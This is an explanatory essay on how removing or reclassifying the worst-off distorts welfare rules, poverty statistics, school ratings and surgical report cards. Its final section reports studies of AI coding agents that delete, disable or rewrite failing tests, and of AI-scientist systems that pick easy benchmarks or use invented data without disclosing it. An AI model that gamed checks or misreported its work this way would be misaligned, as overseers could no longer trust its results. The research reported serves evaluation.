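Bounded weights approach a limit, so each additional person eventually adds almost nothing. The numbers in the table are too small to show this drawback. At θ = ½, the weight is within a thousandth of its limit once there are ten people, so for any real country the rule is practically Bossert's again. For population size to matter among billions of people, θ would have to be extremely close to 1.

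### What the adjusted rule costs

Population-adjusted maximin still ranks the society higher without Ada. If κₙ = n, the five people score 5 × 2 = 10, while the other four alone score 4 × 5 = 20. Adding someone below the current minimum raises the score only if their welfare is more than κₙ/κₙ₊₁ times that minimum. With four existing people, that fraction is four-fifths, so Ada would need a welfare above 4. With a million, she would need more than 99.9999% of the existing minimum. Even if the weight doubled with each extra person, the society would rank higher without her, because 2 is less than half of 5.

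Zuber describes the general fault as a violation of the mere addition principle, which holds that adding a person whose life is worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes things worse. The rule also fails when the added lives are not worth living. If one person has a welfare of −5, adding a thousand more people at −5 leaves the value at −5, although their lives are worse than no life. Zuber concedes that this is probably not a good feature and offers a leximin version that corrects it. The original rule does avoid what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, because it never prefers adding people with negative welfare to adding people with positive welfare.

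Blackorby and colleagues prove that a rule leads to the repugnant conclusion if it treats adding any life worth living, meaning one with positive welfare, as an improvement, and also holds that equality is at least as good as inequality with the same total and that raising everyone's welfare is an improvement. Suppose ten people have a welfare of 100. Adding 981 people at 1 makes things better, and the average of the 991 people is then just under 2. Giving each of them that average does not make things worse, and raising everyone to exactly 2 is a further improvement. So 991 people at 2 are better than ten people at 100. The same steps work however high the first group's welfare is and however low the larger group's is, as long as it is positive.

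A rule that never counts the absence of someone with a good life as an improvement must therefore accept that conclusion or reject a very weak preference for equality. Blackorby and colleagues instead let adding some people with good lives count as bad. They also say that people who never exist have no interests for a rule to respect, so nobody loses by not being born. In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) proves that no theory of population can satisfy a full set of conditions that each look modest and appealing. Maximin's faults are specific to it, but any replacement will violate at least one of these conditions.

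Zuber also applies these rules to the choice of how many descendants to have when they must share a natural resource with the present generation. The present generation chooses how much of the resource to use, how much to leave, and how large the next generation will be. If population size carries no weight, the best choice under maximin is always to have no next generation. Suppose that using up the whole resource would give everyone alive 10 units of consumption, and that any amount left would provide twice as much consumption later. Sharing with an equally large next generation would then bring everyone down to 6.7. Unweighted maximin therefore ranks one final generation at 10 above two generations at 6.7.

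Weights can reverse this, but the result depends heavily on which weights are used. Zuber considers weights of nᶿ, where θ is now an exponent between 0 and 1, and derives how rich the present generation must be before the rule favours having any successors. If the resource doubles as before and welfare rises with consumption along Zuber's illustrative curve, the available consumption per head must be more than 1.6 times the level at which life is barely worth living if θ is 1, 2.6 times if θ is 0.5, and 58 times if θ is 0.1. Every positive exponent makes the weights grow without bound, so all of these versions also lead to the repugnant conclusion.

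### Averages, and how only France survives

The average has the same weakness where births are concerned. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a future in which everyone on Earth has a life well worth living and the French have the best lives. In an alternative future, a disease makes nearly everybody sterile, and French scientists produce just enough antidote for France. All other nations die out. The surviving French are slightly worse off than they would have been in the first future, partly because they have lost foreign art and literature.

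Suppose 60 million French people would have had a welfare of 90 and eight billion other people a welfare of 80, for an average of about 80.1. If only the French live on, at 88, the average is 88. Ranking outcomes by average welfare therefore ranks the future with only France higher, even though the French are worse off in it and nobody is better off. Bossert's rule also ranks it higher, because the minimum rises from 80 to 88.

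Parfit's story is harder for defenders of the average to answer than a story about killing, because it involves sterility. Scoring whole lives would count an early death against the outcome, but here no life is cut short, and the score rises because some people never exist. A defender could reply that the average was only meant to describe how well off a typical person is, and that 88 is correct for that purpose. That seems right, but it gives up the claim that a higher average makes an outcome better.

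### The mortality paradox

Official poverty statistics are weaker than these theories because they typically count only the incomes of people who are alive at the time. Measured poverty therefore falls when a poor person dies, an effect known as the mortality paradox.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in a district are poor. The headcount rate, the share of people below the poverty line, is 20%. If 50 of the poor die in an epidemic, 150 poor people remain among 950, and the rate falls to 15.8%. It would fall by about the same amount if nobody died and 42 people escaped poverty. A clinic that saved those 50 lives would have kept the rate at 20%, so an official comparing the poverty rates of two such districts, one with a clinic and one without, could conclude that the one with the clinic was doing worse.

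Kanbur and Mukherjee correct for this by keeping people who die prematurely in the count and assigning them an income for the years they lost. This requires a reference lifespan, since the dead would otherwise stay in the statistics forever, and a choice of income, which greatly affects measured poverty. Suppose the poverty line is 10 and every poor person in the district had an income of 8. The table gives the headcount rate and the average squared shortfall, which is the Foster–Greer–Thorbecke measure with α = 2.

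| How the 50 dead enter the count | Headcount rate | Average squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 15.8% | 0.0063 |
| At their last income of 8 | 20% | 0.008 |
| At an income above the line | 15% | 0.006 |
| At an income of 0 | 20% | 0.056 |

Assigning the dead their last income returns both measures to their levels before the epidemic. Assigning them an income above the poverty line makes poverty look even lower than leaving them out does, because they are then counted in the population but not among the poor. Assigning them an income of zero makes the second measure seven times as high as it was before anyone died. That might be appropriate if death is the worst deprivation, but the figure then depends more on the value someone has placed on death than on incomes.

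Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere found this sensitivity in real data when they measured old-age poverty in twelve European countries and extended the incomes of people who had died prematurely as if they had lived. The size of the effect depended on the income they assigned to the dead, how heavily the measure weighted large shortfalls, and how people's incomes would have changed with age. They have also proposed a principled choice, which is to assign the income at which a person would be indifferent between living on and dying. The measure then reflects the loss of life as well as the missing poor, although someone still has to estimate that income.

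In *Too Young to Die* (2021), the economists Jean-Marie Baland, Guilhem Cassan and Benoit Decerf avoid assigning incomes to the dead by combining the years people spend in poverty with the years they lose by dying before a chosen age. If that age were 50, someone who died at 30 would add 20 lost years. The economists estimate that leaving out premature deaths understated total global deprivation in 2015 by at least 36%. The estimate depends on the age threshold and on how many years of poverty one lost year is worth.

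### Fixed populations and the ban on killing

A natural defence of all these rules is that they were designed for fixed populations, and that nobody proposed to help the worst-off by killing them. This is persuasive for Rawls, because the difference principle applies only within institutions that already secure everyone's basic rights. A government that killed its poorest citizens would violate a prior principle, so the apparent gain in the minimum could never count in its favour.

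The defence is much weaker where no right forbids the change. Blackorby and colleagues mention prenatal care and aid to developing countries as ordinary policies that affect how many people will live. A family-planning programme that reduced births among the poor might violate nobody's rights, and it could raise the lowest welfare in the next generation without improving anyone's life. A government can't decide whether to count that as progress by appealing to a ban on killing, or by assuming a fixed population, since the policy changes the population.

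Rights also do not fix the measure itself. If an epidemic kills poor people, the headcount rate falls although no one has killed anybody, and a finance minister who reads only the rate will see an improvement. The rate also falls when poor people emigrate, or when they die because a government neglected hospitals in poor areas without intending any deaths. A prohibition on killing may stop an official from lowering the rate by killing poor people, but the rate remains just as misleading in the cases the prohibition does not cover.

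*Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size* develops another approach, in which an option is unjust exactly when it wrongs somebody. Ada's death would then matter because of what it does to Ada, and it would be irrelevant that Ben becomes the worst-off person. The case where Ada is never born is harder. If Blackorby and colleagues are right that nobody loses by not existing, she would have no complaint, and a government choosing between a population with her and one without her would need some other reason to prefer either.

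## Schools and hospitals that removed or reclassified their worst cases

Schools and hospitals have faced much the same choice as the imaginary teacher who strikes Ada off the register. During the 1990s, Texas and Florida began judging schools by test results, England published each school's exam results, and New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery. Most of these scores were pass rates or averages rather than minimums, but they also improve when someone at the bottom leaves.

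Showing that people left is much easier than showing why. A pupil who moves into special education may need it, and a surgeon may be right to turn away a frail patient. The better studies therefore compare people whom a school or hospital had an incentive to remove with similar people whom it had no incentive to remove.

### Pupils whose scores did not count

In the 1996–97 school year, Florida began using a new state test to identify low-performing schools. The scores of pupils in most disability categories, such as "specific learning disabled" and "emotionally handicapped", did not count towards a school's result. School staff had considerable discretion over which pupils to place in these categories, so they could change whose scores counted.

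Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed every pupil in kindergarten through eighth grade in six large Florida counties over eight years. The share of pupils in exempt categories rose from 8.8% in the last year before the test to 10.8% three years later. It had already risen from 7.3% over the previous four years, so some of the later rise would probably have happened without the test.

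The timing of the reclassifications is stronger evidence that schools were responding to the test. Fourth grade was the first grade in which scores had consequences for the school. After the test began, the share of low-income pupils whom schools moved into an exempt category between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. The share for better-off pupils stayed at 1.9%, and neither group's rate changed noticeably at any other elementary grade. A general rise in disability diagnoses would not explain an increase concentrated among low-income pupils in the year before their scores began to count.

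The size of the effect is less certain. Figlio and Getzler's statistical model compares each pupil with the same pupil in other years. Without adjusting for existing trends, they estimate that the test raised the chance of an exempt classification by 5.6 percentage points. With a common trend included, the estimate is 1 point for better-off pupils and 4.9 for low-income pupils. The 4.9-point estimate is still large compared with the raw figures, which show a rise of only 2.6 points among low-income pupils in the three years after the test was introduced.

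From 1993, Texas placed each school in one of four categories, from "low-performing" to "exemplary", mostly according to pass rates. From 1994, a school had to reach the required rate among all its pupils and separately among its White, Hispanic, Black and economically disadvantaged pupils. The lowest group pass rate could therefore decide the rating, which made this an objective based on an extreme. The pass rates excluded pupils who were in special education, took the test in Spanish, were absent on the day of the test or had recently moved into the district. On average, about a quarter of pupils were excluded.

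Suppose a school's rating depends on the pass rate of 100 pupils, 68 of whom will pass, and the next rating requires 70%. If the school exempts three pupils who would fail, its pass rate becomes 68 out of 97, or 70.1%. A school at 40% would not gain a higher rating from the same three exemptions. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, used such differences to predict which groups of pupils a school had most reason to exempt.

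They compared groups within the same school and year. When a group's expected pass rate was holding the school back, its exemption rate rose by 0.6 points more than the rates of other groups. Comparing the same group between years when it was holding the school back and years when it was not gives a larger effect of 1.7 points. By that method, the effect was 2.3 points for Hispanic pupils and 3.9 for Black pupils, with no similar effect for White pupils. In a separate test, schools were 1.6 to 3.4 points more likely to raise their overall exemption rate in years when extra exemptions had become more valuable. Special education and absences accounted for most of that effect.

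Cullen and Reback call the strategic behaviour moderate, which seems right. Exemptions across Texas fell after 1995, largely because the state fixed a clerical problem. Until 1997, a pupil listed as Juan Garcia in the autumn records and John Garcia on the spring test counted as new to the district, and so did not count towards the school's result. Cullen and Reback also cite a comparison of US states in which Hanushek and Raymond found no link between strong accountability policies and special education rates after allowing for flexible time trends. Gaming that shifts a few pupils in schools near a threshold could easily fail to show up in state totals.

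Schools could also keep pupils from the test by suspending them, as well as by placing them in special education. According to Cullen and Reback, later work by Figlio found that Florida schools gave low-performing pupils strategically long suspensions near the testing period.

### Pupils who left the roll in England

The English version is harsher because the pupil leaves the school altogether. Pupils in England take their main exams, GCSEs, at the end of year 11, usually at age 16. Under the Department for Education's *Pupils included in KS4 performance data* (2026), a pupil's results count for a state school if the pupil was on its year 11 roll on 15 January 2026. A pupil who left in December therefore doesn't affect the school's results.

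The schools inspectorate, Ofsted (2019), defines "off-rolling" as removing a pupil from a school without a formal exclusion, mainly for the school's own benefit. It reports that disadvantaged pupils, pupils with special educational needs and pupils with low earlier results are more likely than other pupils to leave the roll.

Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2019) compared the school censuses of January 2017 and January 2018. More than 20,000 pupils had left their schools between year 10 and year 11, and Ofsted did not know where about half of them had gone. Its model identified around 340 schools with exceptionally high numbers of departures two years running, up from about 300 the year before. CYP Now's *Off-rolling analysis reveals steep rise in pupil moves* adds that these schools lost an average of 13 pupils each and accounted for 22% of all departures.

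In a year group of 180 pupils where 108 would pass, the pass rate is 60%. If 13 of those who would have failed leave, it rises to 64.7%.

These counts, now more than eight years old, do not measure off-rolling itself, because pupils also leave when their families move house or when they would do better elsewhere. Ofsted uses the figures to decide what inspectors should ask about, and warned that the rise in flagged schools did not necessarily mean off-rolling was increasing. The Education Policy Institute, a think tank, made what it called the most refined estimate to date of off-rolling's potential size. It found that more than 60,000 year 11 pupils had left a school without explanation over five years, according to the education magazine Tes. The institute also said the figures could not show whether a move was in the pupil's interest.

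Ofsted inspectors found "well established" off-rolling at Ormiston Denes Academy in Suffolk (Allen-Kinross, *Ormiston school rapped for off-rolling pupils to PRU*). They rated the school inadequate but commended it for improving teaching and raising standards. When YouGov (2019) surveyed teachers for Ofsted, many described off-rolling as a way to manipulate exam results and league tables, but some found it hard to distinguish from legitimate moves. A few mentioned schools that temporarily took pupils off the roll to improve absence figures during an inspection.

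English schools can also ask the government to leave out of their results pupils who recently arrived from abroad and whose first language is not English. The Department for Education lists 5,127 such requests in one recent exercise and accepted 91.5% of them. The school's average may rise just as it would if those pupils had left, but they keep their places. Schools can lawfully delete a pupil's name from the roll only on grounds set out in regulations, according to the Department for Education's *Information and evidence required for removing a pupil* (2026).

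### Surgeons who operated on healthier patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Supporters of these "report cards" hoped that patients would choose better hospitals and that weaker hospitals would improve.

Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives several reasons why this did not remove the incentive to avoid sick patients. A surgeon can see that a patient's diabetes is unusually severe when the database records only that the patient has diabetes. A weaker surgeon who takes only easy cases is also hard to tell apart from a good one. Even if the adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the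 bottom of a public list, and the chance of doing well by luck does not make up for that. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

Bypass surgery is usually elective, so surgeons can decline to perform it. A heart attack is an emergency, and hospitals have little control over which patients arrive with one. Dranove and colleagues used this difference to study elderly Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Their data covered about 1.8 million heart-attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

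| Estimated effect of report cards | Bypass patients | All heart-attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital spending in the previous year, a sign of earlier illness | −3.9% | +3.4% |
| Readmission with heart failure within a year | +0.1 points | +0.5 points |
| Death within a year | −1.2 points | +0.45 points |

The first column shows the change a reader of the report cards would have noticed. The death rate among bypass patients fell by 1.2 percentage points, from roughly 11% or 12%. Earlier studies had also found a drop and credited report cards with a dramatic improvement in care. But the patients having bypasses were healthier than before. Among all heart-attack patients, deaths did not fall. The estimated 0.45-point rise in deaths is too uncertain to count as a finding, but the rise in heart failure is statistically significant.

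Sicker patients bore most of the harm. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. The entire increase in bypass surgery went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients also became less likely to receive angioplasty, the main alternative to bypass, although the report cards did not cover it. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about invasive treatment in general.

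Their conclusion that report cards harmed patients on balance comes with limits. The data cover at most the first four years, too short a period for weak surgeons to give up bypasses or for others to retrain. Some of the movement of patients was probably useful, too, since teaching hospitals took on a growing share of the severe cases. And California and Wisconsin, which reported deaths by illness instead of by operation, showed no robust sign of the same shift. A hospital scored on everyone who arrives with a heart attack cannot improve its figures by declining to operate. (Medical trials apply similar reasoning in intention-to-treat analysis, which counts patients in the group they were assigned to whether or not they received the treatment.)

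### The Will Rogers phenomenon

The surgeons' figures improved because they no longer included some patients. Figures can also improve when everyone is still counted but some people change groups. Moving the 5 from {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} to {1, 2, 3, 4} raises the first group's average from 7 to 7.5 and the second's from 2.5 to 3. The nine numbers haven't changed, so their overall average is still 5.

Both averages rise whenever the number that moves is below the average of the group it leaves and above the average of the group it joins. The overall average does not change, because the higher-scoring group now has four members instead of five. The two minimums cannot both rise this way, because adding a member never raises a group's minimum. The name "Will Rogers phenomenon" comes from a joke attributed to the American comedian, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence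 of both states.

*The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) compared lung-cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher in the later cohort, overall and within each of the three main stages. A doctor could reasonably have concluded that treatment had improved for everyone.

However, the later patients had new kinds of scan, which revealed small spreading tumours that earlier doctors would have missed. Patients with these tumours moved from a "good" stage to a "bad" one. They were sicker than the others in the good stage but healthier than most in the bad stage, so the survival rate rose in both. For example, suppose 70 of 100 good-stage patients and 30 of 100 bad-stage patients survive. If 20 patients move from the good stage to the bad stage, and 10 of them survive, the survival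 rate rises to 60 out of 80 (75%) in the good stage and 40 out of 120 (33%) in the bad stage. The total number of survivors is still 100 out of 200.

Moving patients between stages therefore cannot explain why the later cohort also did better overall. Feinstein and colleagues attribute the overall improvement to a "zero-time shift": the later patients were at a more favourable point in the disease when measurement of their survival began. When they grouped patients by symptoms, which new scanners do not alter, the two cohorts had similar survival rates.

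Doctors restaged these patients because the scans gave them better information, not to improve the statistics, and the more accurate staging was probably good for patients. *Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon* (2005) raises the same concern about prostate cancer, where a change in how doctors interpret grades can alter the apparent mix of cases without any biological change. Regrouping can change each group's results whatever the motive, so a statistician has to check for it even when everyone involved is honest.

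Figlio and Getzler predicted that, under a new federal law, schools would deliberately place "ringers" among pupils with disabilities once that group had its own pass mark. For example, moving a fairly strong pupil with mild dyslexia into the disability group would raise that group's average. It would also raise the average of the other pupils if the pupil had scored below it. Figlio and Getzler had not observed schools doing this.

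### Groups too small to count

President George W. Bush signed that law, the No Child Left Behind Act, in January 2002. It was modeled on the Texas system. In each group of pupils in a school, a minimum percentage had to be proficient, or the share who were not had to fall by 10% in a year. If one group missed both targets, the whole school could fail.

The law required at least 95% of pupils in the tested grades to take part, which partly closed the loophole that Cullen and Reback had studied. If 70 of 100 pupils would pass, a school that keeps five of the others at home can raise its pass rate to at most 70 out of 95, or 73.7%. If it could leave out 25 pupils, about the average share that did not count in Texas, its pass rate could in principle reach 93%.

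Small groups remained a problem, and there was a sound statistical reason not to count them. Suppose each pupil has a 75% chance of passing and the required pass rate is 70%. A group of ten would miss the target by chance 22% of the time, compared with about 10% for a group of 100. A school with five separate groups of ten would have at least one group miss the target 72% of the time, even though every pupil had a 75% chance of passing.

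Texas had dealt with this by setting minimum group sizes. A group did not count separately if fewer than 30 of its pupils took the test, or if fewer than 200 did and they made up less than 10% of all pupils tested. No Child Left Behind also let states set their own minimum sizes.

Because a group must reach a minimum size to count, exempting one pupil from a group with exactly 30 tested pupils means that the other 29 no longer count as a group. Their results still count in the school's overall pass rate, but have little effect on it if they are a small minority. Cullen and Reback accounted for this possibility when calculating each school's incentives, but did not estimate how often schools used it. They found that Black pupils, who had the lowest pass rates of the three racial and ethnic groups, were more likely than Hispanic pupils to be in a group too small to count.

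Most of those groups were presumably small because few Black pupils lived nearby, which is not gaming. The effect on the objective is the same, since the school's weakest group drops out of the comparison. A state can also cause this without changing any pupil's record. Raising the minimum group size from 30 to 50 removes every group of 30 to 49 pupils from the ratings. Moffitt and Delcourt's *Accountability Games* mentions anecdotal accounts of states that obeyed the letter of the law while violating its spirit.

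### Pupils who chose weaker classmates

In the cases so far, an institution changed the population. In Texas, families did it too. A policy that began in 1998 guaranteed any pupil who graduated in the top 10% of a Texas high school admission to the state's public universities, including its two most selective, the University of Texas at Austin and Texas A&M. The state had recently lost the right to consider race in admissions, and a separate cut-off for each school was meant to help pupils from poor and minority areas. (In 2009 the legislature limited the guarantee at Austin by capping automatic admissions at 75% of the total from 2010–11.)

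The guarantee depended on a pupil's rank within one school, so a pupil could qualify by changing schools. A pupil had to be at about the 88th percentile statewide to be in the top tenth of a typical high school, but the 56th was enough at the least competitive school.

Cullen, Long and Reback (2013), in *Jockeying for position*, followed six successive year groups from eighth grade to high school, three before the policy and three after. Able pupils with no nearby alternative seemed to attend more competitive schools after the policy than before. But the same pattern appeared in a measure that school choice could not affect, so test scores across Texas were probably converging for some other reason. To remove this distortion, the researchers fixed every school's cut-off at its level for the first year group, so any remaining change had to come from pupils choosing different schools.

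Cullen and colleagues estimate that at least 5% of pupils with both a motive and an opportunity chose a different school to improve their chances. Pupils had a motive if they were likely to apply to one of the two selective universities, and an opportunity if their chance of reaching the top tenth was at least 20 percentage points higher at another nearby school. This amounts to only about 140 pupils per year group, but they made a large sacrifice, attending schools whose cut-offs were 19 percentile points lower on average. Many stayed at the neighbourhood school instead of transferring to a selective one.

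Each newcomer to the top tenth displaces another pupil. About 20% of the White pupils who switched for this reason took a guaranteed place from a Black or Hispanic pupil. Minority pupils switched at a higher rate, but they mostly displaced other minority pupils, so the White share of the guaranteed group rose slightly. The switching also mixed strong and weak pupils a little more, which might help the classmates of those who moved.

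### Evidence of real improvement

Gaming explains only part of the rise in Texas scores. Between 1994 and 1998, the average pass rate in mathematics rose from 41% to 73% for Black pupils and from 52% to 81% for Hispanic pupils. Suppose that the scores of three-quarters of a group's pupils count at the start, and that 41% of those pupils pass. Exempting a further 3.9% of the group, the largest effect that Cullen and Reback found, would raise the pass rate by about two points even if every exempted pupil would have failed. Exempting another 3.9% every year for four years would raise it by about 11 points in total, a third of the actual rise for Black pupils.

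Schools may have achieved some of the remaining gains by drilling pupils for one test. Cullen and Reback say the evidence is mixed on whether gains carried over to other exams. *Incentives, information, and ideals* lists narrowing the curriculum, cheating and reclassifying pupils among the documented responses to accountability.

Dranove and colleagues cite evidence that some poorly rated New York hospitals also changed how they cared for patients, and that highly rated ones gained market share. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke, who found that publishing the figures led to both patient selection and better quality.

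Later outcomes such as degrees and earnings are more convincing evidence than test scores because a school cannot alter them. Deming and three co-authors (2016) followed Texas pupils from the 1990s into adulthood. Pupils at high schools at risk of the lowest rating scored higher on the tests, were more likely to finish a four-year degree, and earned more at age 25. Pupils at schools close to winning a better rating saw no such overall benefit. Those schools put more low-scoring pupils into special education, and their low scorers later completed less education and earned less.

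## AI agents that drop failing tests and hard tasks

Programmers check software with tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with the correct one. An AI coding agent, a language model that can read and edit files and run commands, often works until all the tests pass. If a passing test scores 1 and a failing test scores 0, all the tests pass when the lowest score is 1. An agent can raise this minimum by deleting the failing tests, just as the teacher can raise the lowest mark by removing Ada from the register.

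Suppose a program has 20 tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two of them fail. Deleting one failing test leaves the minimum score at 0, but deleting both raises it to 1. The pass rate, which is a mean, rises with each deletion, from 90% to 94.7% and then to 100%. The number of passing tests stays at 18, so an agent scored on that total would gain nothing. Disabling a test has the same effect as deleting it, because its result no longer counts even though the test stays in the file.

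Removing a test also takes far less effort than removing a pupil. An agent can delete a test file with one command, while the bug behind a failing test may take hours to fix. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer who complained that an AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the bug. If no tests are left, "all tests pass" is still true because none can fail, just as "every pupil passed" is true of a class with no pupils.

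### GenProg and the empty list

The best-known early case involves GenProg, a program that repairs software by simulated evolution and has no understanding of tests. It makes many variants of a faulty program, keeps those that pass the most tests, and varies them again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program with a bug. The tests measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order.

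In each test, the population was the list of numbers to be sorted, and GenProg emptied it. It removed no tests, and removing them could not have raised its score, which was the number of tests passed. A list is in order if, in every neighbouring pair, the second number is no smaller than the first. Given 3, 1 and 2, a correct program returns 1, 2, 3. But the lists 1, 3 and 2, 3 are also in order, and so is an empty list, because it has no pairs. If the test had also required the output to contain the same numbers as the input, only 1, 2, 3 would have passed.

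A human programmer would never offer an empty list as a repair, so the test writers had no reason to guard against it. The same collection reports that GenProg also produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program did not count towards the limit on processor use. GenProg arrived at both results without any intent to deceive, just by varying programs blindly and keeping the ones that scored well.

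### How often coding agents cheat on tests

Zhong and colleagues tested current AI agents on coding tasks that no agent can complete honestly. Each task has a written description and a set of tests, which they altered to contradict the description. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected result of a single test so that, for example, a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added another that requires a different result from the same input.

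The agents were told to follow the description, to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to modify the tests. An agent that passes has therefore broken its instructions, and the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate. The faulty test in each task is like a pupil in the classroom example whom no amount of tutoring can get past a 2.

Of the tasks, 349 came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in large open-source programs, and 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cheated on 49%.

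These rates include every kind of cheating. Zhong and colleagues distinguish between agents that modified the tests and those that left them alone but wrote code that passed them by violating the task description. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, modifying the tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and by the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder. If that share applies to Opus 4.1, which cheated on 50% of the tasks, the model changed the tests in about 40% of all tasks. OpenAI's models cheated in more varied ways, and on the one-off tasks they mostly left the tests unchanged.

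Even the category "modified the tests" covers more than removal. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the condition in a test, which turned a failure into a pass without removing any tests. This is closer to changing Ada's mark in the register than to removing her from it. The share of tasks in which an agent deleted or disabled a test must therefore be lower than the figures for modification, but the study's categories do not show how much lower.

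Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Hiding the tests completely cut cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. As a compromise, the researchers made the tests read-only and restored the originals before scoring, so agents gained nothing by changing them. Performance on these tasks recovered. This worked especially well on Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by changing tests, but it did not stop agents that cheated in their own code. Freezing the list of tests likewise prevents agents from gaining by changing the list, but does not stop them from cheating in their code.

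Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on small puzzles than on larger tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who tests a prompt only on small problems could easily overestimate how well it prevents cheating on larger ones.

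Giving agents several attempts, with reports of which tests had failed, raised the average share of honest tasks solved from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. A plausible reason is that an agent must also pass all the other tests, and on a hard task it often fails those before the impossible test matters.

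Checking the agents' work afterwards helps, but less on realistic tasks. When Zhong and colleagues had other language models read the transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and several newer generations have come out since. Within the Claude family, the newer models in the study cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The rates also come from tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so developers can't use them to estimate how often an agent will tamper with tests in ordinary work, where most bugs are fixable.

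Government evaluators have published broader counts of cheating. In its tests of hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the permitted scope. It uses a language model to review the transcripts and treats its figures as lower bounds, since the model may miss cases. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has searched agents' transcripts on several benchmarks. One of its categories is "solution contamination", in which an agent finds information that the evaluators did not intend it to have. An agent that looks up the answer leaves every test in place, so it cheats without changing the population. Neither body's overall count is a rate of test deletion or comparable with the rates from ImpossibleBench.

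### AI systems that choose their own benchmarks

AI agents that do research often choose their own tasks. Systems called AI scientists can propose an idea, choose the benchmarks, run the experiments and write the paper without human help. If the paper reports an average over those benchmarks, leaving out a hard one raises the average, just as removing Ada does.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. They then made 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, gave them meaningless names and listed them in random order. Each system had to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the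 easier ones.

When The AI Scientist v2 could see the previous scores, it chose from the easiest level 47.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% when Luo and colleagues withheld them. An even spread would give 20%. The two hardest levels together made up 24.9% of its choices with the scores and 41.5% without them. These figures come from about a third of 2,000 runs, because the system did not always state a choice, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

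Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. It chose the first four on the list 82.4% of the time, whatever they were. That is a poor way to choose benchmarks, but it introduces no bias if the list is in random order.

The AI Scientist v2 made its choice before running any experiments, and its bias may come from associating high scores with well-established benchmarks rather than from an attempt to look good. An easy benchmark produces a high absolute score, though not necessarily a large lead over earlier methods, which also score well on it. A reader who doesn't know about the other 16 datasets can't correct for how easy the benchmark is.

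Both systems also changed the population of examples within a dataset. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a properly tested method could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported a higher score in five of 20 runs, and in four of those the score was between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset. Agent Laboratory did one or the other in two of 20 runs, and neither resulting paper disclosed it.

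Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. According to its log, one Agent Laboratory run used invented data to make training faster. Like the doctors who moved lung-cancer patients between stages, a system can change the population for an innocent reason and still end up with a misleading score.

The systems also chose which of their experiments to take forward. Researchers normally develop a method on training and validation data and use the test data once, as a final check. To see whether test results influenced this choice, Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate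 rose from 1% to 10%.

Readers can't easily detect any of this from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether a project contained one of these faults. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code, though it still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. The study covers only two open-source systems, both working on machine learning, so the rates may not carry over to others. Logs seem likely to help more generally, because they record what the system left out.

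### How many methods can look best

The choice of tasks can change a ranking as well as an average. Suppose three forecasting methods make the following errors on four datasets.

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
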